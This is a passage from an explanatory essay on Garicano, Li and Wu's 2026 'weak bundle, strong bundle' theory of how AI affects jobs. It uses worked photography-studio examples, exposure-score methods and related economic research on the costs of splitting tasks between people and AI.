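# Weak and Strong Job Bundles: Garicano, Li and Wu on AI and Employment

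## What the paper argues and what it argues against

In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) argue that AI's effect on an occupation depends on how costly it is to split up the job, as well as on how many parts of the job AI can do. They build a small theoretical model to support this claim. If an employer or customer can cheaply split off the work that AI does well, AI takes over that work and the person keeps a narrower job. The person keeps doing the whole job, with help from AI, when splitting it costs too much.

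Luis Garicano teaches at the London School of Economics and is a former member of the European Parliament. Jin Li and Yanhui Wu are economists at the University of Hong Kong. The three released the paper in March 2026, and the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), a European network of economists, issued a revised version in May. Garicano has long been interested in how work is divided. In *ai research and policy*, an outline of his research, he describes firms as a way to economise on expertise: knowledge is expensive to acquire and pass on, so production workers handle routine problems and send unusual ones to specialists. In the 2026 paper, he, Li and Wu return to the question of who should do which piece of work, now that a machine could do some of it.

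### Tasks, jobs and bundles

A wedding photographer meets the couple beforehand, photographs the day, chooses and retouches the pictures, lays out the album, and writes the emails and invoices. Each of these identifiable pieces of work is a task. The job is the set of tasks that the couple buys together from one person, which economists call a bundle. Most couples see one price for the photographer, with no separate price for retouching.

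Task exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. If AI can help with the retouching, the album and the correspondence, the photographer's exposure is three tasks out of five, or 60%.

Suppose AI becomes very good at retouching. Whether the photographer loses that work depends on whether it can be separated from the shoot without making the album worse, which the 60% doesn't measure. If anyone can feed the raw files to a program and get back pictures the couple likes, a studio can pay one person to take the photographs and use software for the rest. Garicano, Li and Wu call this kind of job a weak bundle. But choosing the pictures well may depend on having been there, and on knowing that the slightly blurred one shows a grandmother nobody expected to come. Sending the files elsewhere then produces a worse album, and that loss is an unbundling cost. If it is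 bigger than the saving, the job is a strong bundle, and the couple does better with a photographer who uses AI and still does everything.

### From exposure to job loss

Garicano, Li and Wu argue against the view that an occupation will lose employment or earnings if AI can do many of its tasks. This view assumes that those who used to pay people for these tasks will buy them from AI instead because it is cheaper, leaving people in the occupation with less to sell. On this view, exposure is almost all that matters, so a photographer with 60% exposure is in more trouble than a florist with 20%.

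Garicano discusses forecasts about AI's abilities in *The task is not the job*, an essay for Silicon Continent, the newsletter he writes with Pieter Garicano. He cites a forecast by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, that AI will fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff within 12 to 18 months. He assumes for the sake of argument that such forecasts are right about the technology, and asks whether the jobs would then disappear.

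Garicano, Li and Wu answer that this does not follow, because labour markets price jobs, not tasks. The couple wants a record of the wedding, so their demand for retouching is tied to their demand for the rest of the work. The inference assumes that demand for retouching can move to a cheaper supplier by itself, but somebody has to separate it from the rest before it can move to AI. A list of tasks does not show the cost of separating it.

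Much therefore depends on how costly it is in practice to separate a job's tasks. If the cost is close to zero in most occupations, the older inference from exposure to job losses is roughly right, and Garicano and his co-authors have corrected a step in the reasoning without much changing the forecast. If the cost is high in many occupations, exposure could be a poor guide to which jobs shrink. The paper is theoretical and does not estimate unbundling costs for any occupation, so it cannot settle the question.

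### How researchers score exposure

Economists were describing occupations as sets of tasks well before the current generation of AI, mainly to explain why earlier technology displaced people who did routine work. The best-known scores for language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). The paper starts from O*NET, a US database that breaks 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks.

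For each task, raters judged whether access to a language model would cut the time a person needs by at least half, with no loss of quality. The task counted as directly exposed if ChatGPT alone would save that much time. If the saving would require extra software built on top of the model, such as an image system, the task went into a separate category. All other tasks counted as not exposed. Human raters and GPT-4 both scored the tasks, with slightly different instructions.

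The team then added the tasks up by occupation in three ways. The lowest measure counts only the directly exposed tasks, and the highest also counts every task that needs extra software. The measure the team mostly used lies between them and gives the software-dependent tasks half weight. For the photographer, correspondence would probably be directly exposed, while retouching and album layout would need image software. With equal weights for all five tasks, the scores are:

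- lowest measure: 1/5 = 20%
- middle measure: (1 + ½ + ½)/5 = 40%
- highest measure: 3/5 = 60%

(In their main occupation scores, Eloundou and colleagues gave an occupation's core tasks twice the weight of its supplementary ones.)

The famous figures use the middle measure. About 80% of US workers were in occupations where language models could affect at least 10% of the tasks, and about 19% were in occupations where they could affect half or more. Other measures give very different results. By the human ratings, 3% of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to a language model alone, and up to 49% had at least half exposed once the raters allowed for other software. The version published in *Science* in 2024, also called *GPTs are GPTs*, leads with this spread, from 1.8% of jobs with simple interfaces to just over 46% with current and likely future software.

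All of these numbers are out of date, because the raters had the models of early 2023 in mind, and new scores would surely be higher. But new scores would not fill the gap that Garicano, Li and Wu point to. Better models change which tasks AI can do, and the three ask what happens to a job once AI can do some of its tasks.

Eloundou and colleagues defined exposure "without distinguishing between labor-augmenting or labor-displacing effects". They asked raters about assisting AI, a tool that helps a person do the whole job faster. The job loss people fear usually requires autonomous AI, which does the task by itself. The scores do not completely separate the two, since the team found in its checks that a 50% time saving corresponded closely to whether the software could do the core of a task or nearly all of it. Even so, a task that AI can do from start to finish may belong to a job that nobody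 can cheaply split.

The team also doubted whether occupations break down fully into tasks. A task list may miss skills that everyone in a trade takes for granted, and some tasks depend on others that come before them. If the breakdown misrepresents how most work gets done, they wrote, their exposure analysis would largely be invalid. They mention the odd result that barbers had reasonably high exposure, which arose because the scoring ignored how important each task is to the occupation. Presumably a barber's paperwork counted for too much relative to cutting hair.

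The mistake is mostly in how people have used the scores. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Alex Imas writes that when people hear a job is "80% exposed", they picture 80% of it disappearing. His example is a ranking of occupations that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made over a weekend. It spread quickly online as a list of doomed jobs, and Karpathy had to explain that the score was a rough, AI-generated measure of how digital each job is. Imas also points out that the standard method, which averages over tasks, implicitly treats them as separable, as if automating one had no effect on how well the worker does the others.

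Some researchers explicitly predict job losses from exposure. *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* (2026), by Digital Planet, a research group at Tufts University, distinguishes exposure from "vulnerability", the likelihood that exposure turns into lost jobs or major restructuring. The group projects that 9.3 million US jobs are vulnerable over the next two to five years, with a range from 2.7 to 19.5 million depending on how fast employers adopt AI. The projection excludes any new jobs that AI might create. One of the paper's main findings is that each additional percentage point of job automation brings 0.75 percentage points of job loss.

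Applying such a rate is more careful than treating exposure as job loss. But a rate applied across the economy averages over jobs whose tasks are easy to separate and jobs whose tasks are not. If the bundle argument is right, two occupations with the same amount of automation could have very different job losses, one well above the average and the other well below it.

Some evidence suggests that exposure is a weak predictor. In the Financial Times' *What the AI ‘jobpocalypse’ narrative misses*, John Burn-Murdoch calls AI's ability to do a task an ambiguous signal and reports that the most exposed occupations have so far been as likely to grow as to shrink. This fits the bundle argument but hardly tests it. His explanations include strong demand for cheaper services and rules that forbid full automation, and either could produce the same pattern in occupations whose tasks are easy to separate.

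### What changed between March and May

Garicano, Li and Wu altered their abstract between the two versions of the paper, and two of the changes affect what they are claiming.

In March, Garicano, Li and Wu wrote that AI narrows the job in weak-bundle occupations, "leading to the standard task-substitution channel", in which machines take over work and employers need fewer people. In the May version, they write that the narrowing has this effect only "once product demand is sufficiently inelastic". Demand is inelastic when a 1% fall in price raises purchases by less than 1%. If AI makes wedding photography much cheaper, couples who would never have hired anyone may start to do so, and there could be as much work as before for people who only take the pictures. Jobs are lost when lower prices no longer bring in enough new customers. A weak bundle therefore doesn't by itself imply job loss,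 though a reader of the March abstract could easily have thought it did.

The other change concerns pay. In March the authors concluded that bundling protects jobs and "the labor share". In May they replaced "the labor share" with "workers' share of downstream revenue". Economists often use "labour share" for the part of a country's income that goes to workers, and a model of one occupation with two tasks gives little basis for conclusions about that. The narrower May wording refers to the part of customers' spending on the final product that goes to the people who do the work.

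Workers' share of what customers pay for a service and their share of national income can move in different directions. Wedding photographers might keep their share of what couples pay while workers' share of national income falls, for example because spending shifts towards goods that need very little labour. Garicano accepts something like this in his Silicon Continent essay, writing that the labour share may fall in aggregate even as human-intensive sectors grow. But the essay is less guarded than the May abstract about weak bundles, because he writes there that a weak bundle means a narrower role and a smaller share for labour, with no condition about demand.

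### How the press read it

Early coverage concentrated on the threat. In *AI threatens jobs that can be ‘unbundled’* (27 March 2026), the trade magazine CIO reported that jobs are at greater risk when employers can easily separate the tasks AI does well from those that need a person. This is fair as a comparison between two kinds of job, and the abstract did not yet include the condition about demand. But the article ends with percentages of jobs affected, 57% for writers and authors and 55% for both computer programmers and web designers, which a hurried reader could mistake for measurements of weak bundles. They are projections from Digital Planet. Garicano, Li and Wu did not produce them or measure any job losses themselves.

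By November the emphasis had reversed. Owens (2026), in *Take the messy job*, a human-resources magazine article about the three economists' book *Messy Jobs*, presented them as arguing that AI will spare more work than pessimists expect. That is closer to the tone of Garicano's essay, but the paper does not say that jobs are safe. Garicano, Li and Wu call bundling "a force that protects jobs", which leaves room for other forces to outweigh it. The protection also lasts only as long as tasks remain expensive to separate. Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), a summary of a talk he gave at Princeton in July, describes unbundling as the real threat to workers, because if coordination gets cheaper, AI does more of the tasks and only "shells of jobs" remain.

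The economist Noah Smith did notice the condition about demand. In Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses*, he explains that weakly bundled jobs begin to decline only when cheaper output stops attracting enough extra buyers. Until then, people in those jobs have plenty to do. His one-line summary, that AI replaces weakly bundled jobs much faster than strongly bundled ones, is a little too strong, because in the paper AI takes over a task and a smaller job remains.

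The Financial Times offered the most useful reading in April, applying the distinction within a single occupation in a passage reprinted in That AI Thing's *weekend ai reads for 2026-04-17* (2026). Junior developers and contractors mostly write code to someone else's specification, and an employer can hand that work to AI without disrupting anything else. Senior developers combine coding with knowledge of the business and work across several teams, so their coding is much harder to separate from the rest of their work. An exposure score for "software developer" would be the same for both groups. Hiring has held up better for senior developers than for junior ones, which the newspaper takes as support for the idea. This evidence is suggestive, but the two groups differ in many other ways, and the comparison includes no measure of how separable their tasks are.

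## When AI takes over a task and when it only helps with it

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* models a job with two tasks, one of which AI can do. The AI can assist with that task inside the job, so that one person still does both tasks, or it can supply the task by itself while a person supplies the other, which Garicano and colleagues call the residual task. What happens to the worker depends on which arrangement is cheaper or better for whoever pays.

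AI saves a worker time whether it takes over a task or only helps with it, so the worker can finish more in a day. For example, a photographer who spends an hour shooting each portrait session and another hour retouching it can finish four sessions in an eight-hour day. If software halves the retouching time, the photographer can finish five, with half an hour left over. If software does all the retouching, the photographer can spend all eight hours shooting and finish eight sessions.

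### Assisting and autonomous AI

In the talk that Markus' Academy summarised, Garicano compared AI that helps with a task to cruise control, and AI that takes it over to autonomous driving. With cruise control somebody still has to steer and watch the road, whereas an autonomous car needs no driver. Once AI is good enough to finish a task without anybody's help, it has crossed what he calls the "autonomy threshold" and can take a person's place. Until then it complements people. He told the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, that self-driving cars have already passed the threshold, and that driving is an unusually well-defined and repetitive task.

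Many older machines also work without oversight. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) gives cash machines, dishwashers, electronic toll collectors and automatic transmissions as examples.

Other economists had already built models around this distinction. Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2024), assume that autonomous AI can be either a co-worker or a co-pilot, while non-autonomous AI can only be a co-pilot. They find that autonomous AI produces more output but mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, whereas non-autonomous AI benefits the least knowledgeable most. Garicano's *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (2025) also made autonomy central, arguing that if AI is plentiful but can't work alone, everybody stays in work, though wages move closer together.

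In those models, whether AI works alone depends on the technology, but the 2026 paper makes it depend on the job as well. The same AI may work alone in one occupation and only assist in another, where it costs too much to separate the task from the rest of the worker's job.

A product built for one role may do badly in the other. The software for reading medical scans that The Atlantic discusses was an automation tool, but radiologists' full range of work could not be automated. A radiologist who disagreed with the software had to choose between its best guess and her own judgement, so it did not work much like an assistant. The two-task model is simplest if one AI can fill either role equally well, but in practice developers may have to design the assisting version separately.

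### Where the cost of splitting comes from

In 1937 Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when people could simply make contracts with one another, and answered that arranging everything through markets is expensive. In *May Your Job Be Messy*, the journalist Peter Coy describes the argument of Garicano and his co-authors as Coase's theory applied to jobs instead of companies. An employer gives several tasks to one person because coordinating several people would cost more.

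The paper also draws on work by Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, who argued in 1992 that coordination costs limit how far people specialise. Garicano illustrated this with a historian who studies only 13 May 1775. However well she knew that day, the effort of coordinating with the specialists in 12 May and 14 May would outweigh the benefit of her extra expertise. In the bundle model, the unbundling cost limits specialisation in the same way.

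### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from Garicano, Li and Wu. In the portrait studio, retouching is task A and photographing is task B. Each takes one hour, and the wage is 1 per hour.

Without AI, a session costs the studio 2. Assisting AI is free and halves the retouching time, so the session costs 1.5. Autonomous AI does all the retouching for 0.2. The studio then pays 1 for the photographer's hour, 0.2 for the software, and an unbundling cost of c, for a total of 1.2 + c. Splitting the job saves money if this total is less than 1.5, so c has to be below 0.3.

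At this wage, 0.3 pays for 18 minutes of somebody's time. If explaining the job to the software, checking its pictures and fixing the bad ones takes less than 18 minutes a session, and customers like the result just as much, the studio should split the job. If this work takes longer, the photographer should keep the retouching and use AI to do it faster.

Suppose one studio takes staff portraits for company directories and another photographs families. The staff portraits all have the same light and the same grey background, so the software needs little instruction, and c is 0.1. Retouching the family photos well depends on things the photographer heard during the session, such as the parents asking to keep the scar on their son's chin. The photographer would have to pass all of this on to the software or accept mistakes, so c is 0.6.

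| | No AI | Assisting AI | Autonomous AI | What the studio does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff portraits (c = 0.1) | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | Gives the retouching to AI |
| Family portraits (c = 0.6) | 2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | Keeps the photographer on both tasks, with AI's help |

The staff portraits are a weak bundle. The job splits, its cost falls to 1.3, and the photographer only takes pictures. The family portraits are a strong bundle, and their cost stays at 1.5.

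The photographer's hour behind the camera costs 1 in either arrangement, so it drops out of the comparison. What matters is how much human time retouching would still take with AI's help, and what the software charges to do it alone. More generally, the studio splits the job if

c < (cost of the human time still spent on A with assisting AI) − (price of autonomous AI for A).

In the example, the threshold is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. A job is a weak bundle if its unbundling cost is below the threshold and a strong bundle if it is above. At the threshold, the studio has no reason to prefer either arrangement.

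A threshold definition makes bundle strength a matter of degree, but some descriptions of the idea are more absolute. Garicano and colleagues describe strong-bundle occupations as ones where tasks are "not independently reallocable". Noahpinion similarly writes that the same person has to do all the parts, or nobody can do the job. The three economists call most jobs "bundles of tasks that must be performed together" in a passage from *Messy Jobs* quoted in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026).

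Taken literally, these descriptions imply that c is infinite, and if most jobs were like that, there would be few weak bundles. But Garicano, Li and Wu start from how *costly* it is to unbundle a task, which suggests that the cost can be large or small. The difference matters for forecasting because changes in AI may make a job worth splitting if the cost is large but finite, but not if the tasks really are inseparable.

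### What separation costs look like in practice

Software development gives some idea of what c could include. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records of 300 million work events, including code changes and calendar entries, to study 718 firms. The firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare early adopters with firms that had not yet adopted the tools.

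Coding assistants and more independent coding agents both made people more productive at coding, but these gains did not fully carry through to software output or employment. With agents, human code review became a bottleneck that limited some of the benefit of faster coding. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision.

Chen and Stratton's results suggest that the price of the software (0.2 in the portrait studio) can be a poor guide to what it costs to hand over a task. An employer who forgets about the reviewing will think that more jobs are weak bundles than actually are. The results don't measure c, however, because engineers reviewed their colleagues' code long before AI, and Chen and Stratton did not compare the cost of splitting up an engineer's job with the cost of keeping it together.

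### Why the same job can be weak or strong

Under this definition, the strength of an occupation's bundle can change over time because it depends partly on AI's price and abilities, which also change.

Suppose the price of autonomous retouching falls from 0.2 to 0.05. The threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.45, so a studio with an unbundling cost of 0.4 now splits a job it used to keep whole. The family portraits, with an unbundling cost of 0.6, remain a strong bundle. A lower price alone can't change that, because even free software would raise the threshold only to 0.5.

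Higher quality might lead the studio to split even the family portraits. If customers would pay 0.4 more for pictures retouched entirely by AI than for pictures the photographer retouched with AI's help, the studio could accept an unbundling cost of up to 0.7, enough for the split. In Noahpinion's account of the paper, employment in strongly bundled work resists automation "until AI capabilities get extremely good". The example suggests that the change could come late partly because AI has to be good enough both to do the task and to make up for everything lost by separating it from the rest of the job.

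Better AI can also make a bundle stronger. If improvements in assisting AI cut the photographer's retouching time from half an hour to a quarter of an hour, keeping the job whole costs only 1.25. The threshold falls to 0.05, which is below the staff portraits' unbundling cost of 0.1, so they become a strong bundle and the photographer does the retouching again. The effect of AI's progress at a task therefore depends on whether it is improving faster as an assistant or as a replacement.

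AI assistance can help hold a job together. The family studio keeps the photographer on both tasks because AI has made the photographer cheaper at retouching. If the only AI available were autonomous, the studio would split the job, since splitting it would cost 1.8 and keeping it together would still cost 2.

Higher wages can also lead a firm to split a job. If the hourly wage doubles to 2 and the software still costs 0.2, the threshold rises to 0.8, and the family studio splits the job if its unbundling cost is still 0.6. Imas likewise writes that firms are much more likely to automate when labour costs rise. But if the 0.6 pays for 36 minutes of somebody's time, it also doubles, to 1.2, and the studio keeps the job whole.

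*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a theory paper about how firms divide up sequences of tasks, describes the same link between wages and separation costs in reverse. In the paper, part of the cost of a hand-off is paying one worker to wait while another finishes. When AI reduces the skill a job requires, the waiting worker's wage is lower, so the firm has less reason to avoid the hand-off. If that is right, the separation cost c depends partly on AI, and treating it as fixed will make some bundles look stronger than they are.

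### Exposure, difficulty and complementarity

The photographers in the two studios have the same task exposure, 50%, because AI can do one of their two tasks. Both studios can buy the same software at the same price, but only one photographer loses the retouching to AI.

In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay for the Economic Innovation Group, the economist Joshua Gans also points out that two occupations may have the same average exposure even if it is concentrated in a few tasks in one and spread across the whole bundle in the other. If AI can do all of the retouching and none of the photographing, the studio can remove a whole task from the job. If AI can do half of each, the average is the same, but a person may have to stay involved in both. Which tasks AI can finish would therefore affect the studio's choice even if c were zero.

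A bundle is strong when its tasks are costly to separate, but people also tend to confuse strength with difficulty. According to Owens, the main idea of *Messy Jobs* is that the messiest jobs, rather than the hardest, are the most likely to survive. In the portrait studio, difficulty affects the price and quality of AI retouching, but it doesn't directly affect how costly the retouching is to separate from the rest of the job. Removing a reflection from somebody's glasses might take a person years to learn, but anyone can send the file to a program that does it. Choosing between two nearly identical frames takes no special training, though it may need somebody who knows that the grandmother hates her profile.

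Complementarity is harder to distinguish from bundle strength, and some researchers don't distinguish the two. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), which uses job postings from an online marketplace, summarises the theory by contrasting weak bundles with jobs held together by "stronger task complementarities". In economics, two tasks are complements in production when doing more or better work on one makes the other more valuable. Photographing and retouching are complements, since there is nothing to retouch without a photograph. But this is true of both the staff portraits and the family portraits, and only the family portraits are a strong bundle.

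A bundle is strong when there is an advantage to having *the same person* do both tasks. A car's engine and brakes are useless without each other, but different workers can make them. Garicano used a case of pure complementarity when he told Mounk that if AI did 99 tasks and the 100th still needed a human, the human would be the scarce part and would capture the income. (Mounk replied that this depends on how many people can do the 100th task.) Complementarity makes the remaining task in that example valuable, but it did not stop AI from taking over the other 99.

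The freelance paper's wording is reasonable for one kind of complementarity, where doing one task can teach a person something that improves their work on the other. Splitting the tasks then loses that benefit, which is one cause of high unbundling costs. This is narrower than tasks being complements, so measuring bundle strength by whether tasks go together in production will classify too many jobs as strong.

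According to Markus' Academy, Garicano says that the autonomy threshold rises with the "messiness" of a job, and that messiness rises as tasks become bundled. This is a convenient way to explain that AI needs to be better before it can take over part of a complicated job, but it combines two obstacles that can change at different times, AI's inability to do a task and the cost of separating that task from others. In the portrait studio, AI retouches equally well for both photographers, and only the cost of separating retouching from their other work differs.

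### Jobs with a single task

The distinction between weak and strong bundles applies only to jobs with at least two tasks, because a single task has nothing to be separated from. For example, suppose a retoucher's only task is to retouch pictures for one hour per session. The work costs 1 when a person does it, 0.5 when a person does it with AI, and 0.2 when AI does it alone. The studio therefore buys the software, and the retoucher has no task left.

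Many such jobs exist because somebody separated the tasks earlier. If the studio had already divided the work between a photographer and a retoucher, it had to pass files and instructions between them. Replacing the retoucher with software keeps that handoff without adding another, though it may become easier or harder to manage. Past specialisation can therefore expose a worker to complete replacement, even in a trade where the tasks were once expensive to divide.

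Imas gives another reason to expect trouble for jobs with few tasks. Adopting AI is costly, so an organisation has more reason to invest in it if it can automate an entire job. The example is consistent with this. Compared with using no AI, the studio saves 80% of the cost of the specialist retoucher, but only 35% of the cost of a staff portrait session when the photographer stays on, because it still has to pay for the photographing and the separation. If setting up the software costs the same in both cases, the studio would do better to look for savings in what it spends on the specialist.

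Garicano and his co-authors treat simple jobs separately in their book. Coyle (2026), in *A big catch-up*, an economist's round-up of her reading, describes three categories of jobs. AI can take over the first entirely, since the work is simple and clearly specified. The second mixes work that AI can do with other work, and these jobs will change shape. The third depends on dealing with people and persuading them, and AI may help there without changing the job fundamentally. Coy's examples of the simple kind include a coder writing one function in a well-specified program and a junior lawyer drafting a routine clause.

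Those examples are tasks, though, and few people spend a whole career on one of them. The number of tasks in a job depends on who lists them. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in a comment reposted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), asks whether you could divide your own job into well-defined tasks such that automating each would automate the whole job. He suspects that most people would say no, but would find the idea plausible for jobs they understand less well. A researcher may list a single task for a retoucher and miss the phone calls to calm a nervous client, which the retoucher knows about. If the missing work matters and is hard to separate from the rest, the job is a strong bundle.

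### Jobs where AI can do everything

Bundling protects a worker only while at least one task in the bundle still needs a person. Suppose an AI photo booth can take the portraits for 0.2 and retouch them for 0.2. A session then costs 0.4, with no unbundling cost because no work passes between a person and the software. The family photographer loses the 0.6 of protection.

Coy writes that AI sometimes takes over the whole bundle of tasks but more often takes over only parts of it. His example of a whole takeover, which comes from Garicano's talk, is the job of a store greeter or receptionist. The job is messy because every visitor wants something different, but a kiosk may still replace the worker because the thinking isn't difficult. Garicano concludes that messiness protects a job only when it comes with cognitive difficulty. So a strong bundle may not be worth much to the worker if all its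 tasks are easy, even though difficulty and bundle strength are different things.

A strong bundle can even make complete replacement more likely. Suppose the booth photographs people badly, and repeat sittings and refunds bring the cost of its photography to 1.2. A photographer does that part better, at a cost of 1, assuming no help from AI behind the camera. The booth's total cost, including retouching, is 1.4.

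Staff portraits are a weak bundle, so the studio keeps a photographer and automates only the retouching, at a cost of 1.3. The photographer keeps part of the job. Family portraits are a strong bundle, and splitting the two tasks would add 0.6 to the cost. The studio therefore compares a photographer who does both tasks for 1.5 with a booth that does both for 1.4. It chooses the booth, and the photographer loses the whole job.

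This happens only when the booth's photography costs between 1.1 and 1.3, so it isn't a general rule. But the requirement that protects strong bundles also explains it. If tasks have to stay together, they have to stay together for AI as well, so an employer may accept an AI that is worse at one of them in order to get both from the same place. Garicano, Li and Wu describe bundling as protection against AI that can do one task, and it would be a mistake to assume that it also protects against AI that can do the entire job.

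### What two tasks leave out

In a model with two tasks, an employer can split the job in only one place. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* gives a formula for longer sequences, in which n consecutive tasks can be grouped into jobs in 2^(n−1) ways. That makes two ways for two tasks, 16 for the five tasks of a wedding photographer, and 512 for ten tasks.

More tasks also allow savings that the two-task example cannot show. Suppose AI could save 0.3 on retouching but the hand-off costs 0.4, so the studio doesn't use it. If AI then learns to lay out the album, saving another 0.3, and one hand-off covers both tasks, the studio saves 0.6 and pays 0.4. It now hands both tasks to AI, though it would not have handed over either one alone. Gans writes in EIG's essay that adoption can be "lumpy" in this sort of way because automating one task changes the return to automating another. A job might therefore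 look stable for years and then change a great deal at once.

The example also leaves out the possibility that the studio redesigns the job that remains. A photographer who stops retouching could start selling prints or managing bookings, which would be rebundling. In Gans's *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, AI can rearrange jobs even without automating any task, just by making it easier to pass on context. Gans also finds that an expert's bundle can be protected while a less expert job that used to supply the automated task disappears. If the family photographer had an assistant who did the retouching, the photographer might take it back with AI's help, and the studio would no longer need the assistant.

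The workers in the example are identical, but real workers differ. In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann build a model in which people have different skills at different tasks. When AI takes over one task, the remaining tasks matter more, so the effect on a worker's wage depends on all of their skills. A studio might have one photographer who is excellent at taking photographs and another who has made a living from careful retouching. Splitting the job could help the first and ruin the second, even though both had the same job title and bundle.

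Finally, the example assumes that every minute AI saves goes into more work for the studio. Garicano told Mounk about a Chinese chief executive who believed that much of the gain was being "smoked in the corridor". The company's IT staff solved problems faster, then went home earlier or played video games. If the photographer keeps half the time that assisting AI saves, the studio still pays for 45 minutes of retouching instead of 30, and the threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.55, which gives an employer more reason to split the job.

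In work on related incentive problems within jobs, the economist Matthias Fahn finds that AI can lower wages and even profits when it makes effort more expensive to motivate. He also finds that workers who can adopt AI on their own may do so even when this leaves both them and their employer worse off. In the portrait studio example, the employer picks the cheapest column of the table. A real employer may have to choose without knowing how staff will use the saved time, and may not learn how large c is until the studio has tried having the retouching done elsewhere.

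## Why some tasks are hard to separate

In the portrait studio, the unbundling cost was a single number, 0.1 for the staff portraits and 0.6 for the family portraits. Garicano and colleagues also treat it as a single quantity. Applying the idea to real jobs requires knowing where the cost comes from. In his Silicon Continent essay, Garicano argues that tasks are costly to separate when nobody can predict which of them a customer will need, when doing one makes a person better at another, or when it is hard to tell afterwards who contributed what.

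### Unpredictable demand

A customer calls a company about a small software bug, but the real problem is with their account. If the company had known this before the call, it could have given the bug to AI and the account problem to a person. But it only finds out during the call, and by then a hand-off means somebody new has to learn what has happened so far. Garicano writes that AI handles the routine part well and the delicate part poorly, and that constant hand-offs are expensive.

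The idea that hand-offs limit the division of work has a long history in economics. Adam Smith thought the main limit was the size of the market. Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, argued that the cost of coordinating specialists is more often what stops people from specialising further. In their model, a team of n people divides the tasks equally. Each person gets better by practising a narrower range of tasks, so output per person, B, rises with n. The coordination cost per person, C, rises too. Net output per person is

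y = B(H, n) − C(n),

where H is general knowledge. The best team size is the one at which a further specialist would add as much to C as to B.

Suppose, for illustration, that B is 10√n and each additional team member adds 2.5 to C. Someone working alone produces 10. In a team of four, each person produces 20 − 7.5 = 12.5, the most possible at any team size. In a team of nine, each produces 30 − 20 = 10, the same as someone working alone. If each additional member added a third less to C, the best team size would rise from four to nine.

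Becker and Murphy give the example of paediatricians. Most don't specialise in a single childhood disease, although they would learn more about it if they did. This is because parents often don't know what is wrong with their child, and would have to see several specialists to get adequate care. Some doctors do specialise in children's cancers and liver diseases, which take a lot of knowledge to detect and treat.

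Becker and Murphy's theory needs an adjustment for AI. Their workers start out identical, and dividing the work is worthwhile because people improve with practice, but AI can do a task cheaply without specializing in it. Garicano, Li and Wu in effect keep the coordination cost and replace the benefit of practice with the savings from using AI.

Garicano's evidence comes from Hangzhou, where Wu spent time with a leading Chinese customer-service firm. For two years the firm had used an AI model built for its field, but it still needed human agents. They were better at recognising what customers meant but did not say outright, and at avoiding conversations that end up on social media. A senior manager said that separating this work from the routine calls would require "frequent switches between the AI and human modes", and that coordinating them would cost too much. This is one manager's opinion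 about one firm, and the wording suggests that the manager was predicting the cost of an arrangement the firm had not tried.

Garicano's earlier research gives a good reason to doubt that unpredictable demand keeps tasks bundled in one job. In the firms he describes in *ai research and policy*, production workers pass unusual problems to experts, so nobody has to know in advance which problems will be unusual. A customer-service firm could similarly have AI answer every call and pass on the ones it can't handle. Paediatricians already do something similar when they refer a child to a cancer specialist.

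Whether this works depends on how many calls need a hand-off and what each hand-off costs. Suppose an agent with AI's help costs $5 a call, and AI alone costs $1. If 30% of calls turn out to be difficult and the firm could identify them beforehand, the average call would cost $2.20. If it can't, and AI has to start every call, the average rises to $2.50 plus the cost of the hand-offs. Unpredictability by itself therefore costs only 30 cents a call. The hand-offs have to be quite expensive before the firm would do better to have people answer everything:

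| Share of calls that turn out to be difficult | Hand-off cost above which people should take every call |
|---|---|
| 10% | $35.00 |
| 30% | $8.33 |
| 50% | $3.00 |
| 70% | $0.71 |

Escalation is clearly better when difficult calls are rare. It is much less attractive when most calls include something difficult, or when one conversation goes back and forth several times. If 30% of calls are difficult, four switches at $2.50 each would be enough to make the split a bad idea. The Hangzhou manager complained about *frequent* switches, which fits repeated back-and-forth better than a single transfer to an expert.

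Escalation also requires the AI to detect calls it can't handle. If it misses one delicate call in a hundred, and each miss costs the firm about $250 in lost business and bad publicity, the entire saving in the 30% case disappears even if hand-offs are free. The Hangzhou firm kept its agents partly because they notice unspoken problems, and the AI would need the same ability to decide when to hand a call to them. Garicano's reply to his own earlier theory is therefore reasonable, but it depends on how often AI misjudges a call, which better AI could change.

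### Spillovers between tasks

Even if everyone knew in advance what a job would involve, it might still be better for one person to do all of it. A historian who studied only 13 May 1775, for example, would have trouble understanding that day's events, because they depend on what came before. Becker and Murphy also discuss people who take degrees in both law and economics to avoid relying on a colleague from the other field. Such joint degrees are less common in health economics, because a medical degree is a much bigger investment. It is worthwhile for one person to do two kinds of work only if the benefit exceeds the investment needed to learn both.

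In *Three Ways to Think About AI and Jobs*, published in The Atlantic in June 2026, the journalist Rogé Karma gives the example of a trial lawyer. She may spend most of her time reading case law, studying the facts and drafting an opening argument, and far less in court. A language model could in theory do much of this preparation. But in court she has to cross-examine witnesses, answer the judge and respond to the other side, and she can't do this from a script. Karma concludes that to do it she needs to have done much of the preparation herself.

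The other job belongs to a friend of Karma's, a recruiter at a large human-resources firm who used to spend most of the day sifting through résumés. AI now does the sifting, and the friend spends the time finding candidates, talking to hiring managers, interviewing and negotiating offers. Karma says the friend is no worse at these tasks without reading every résumé.

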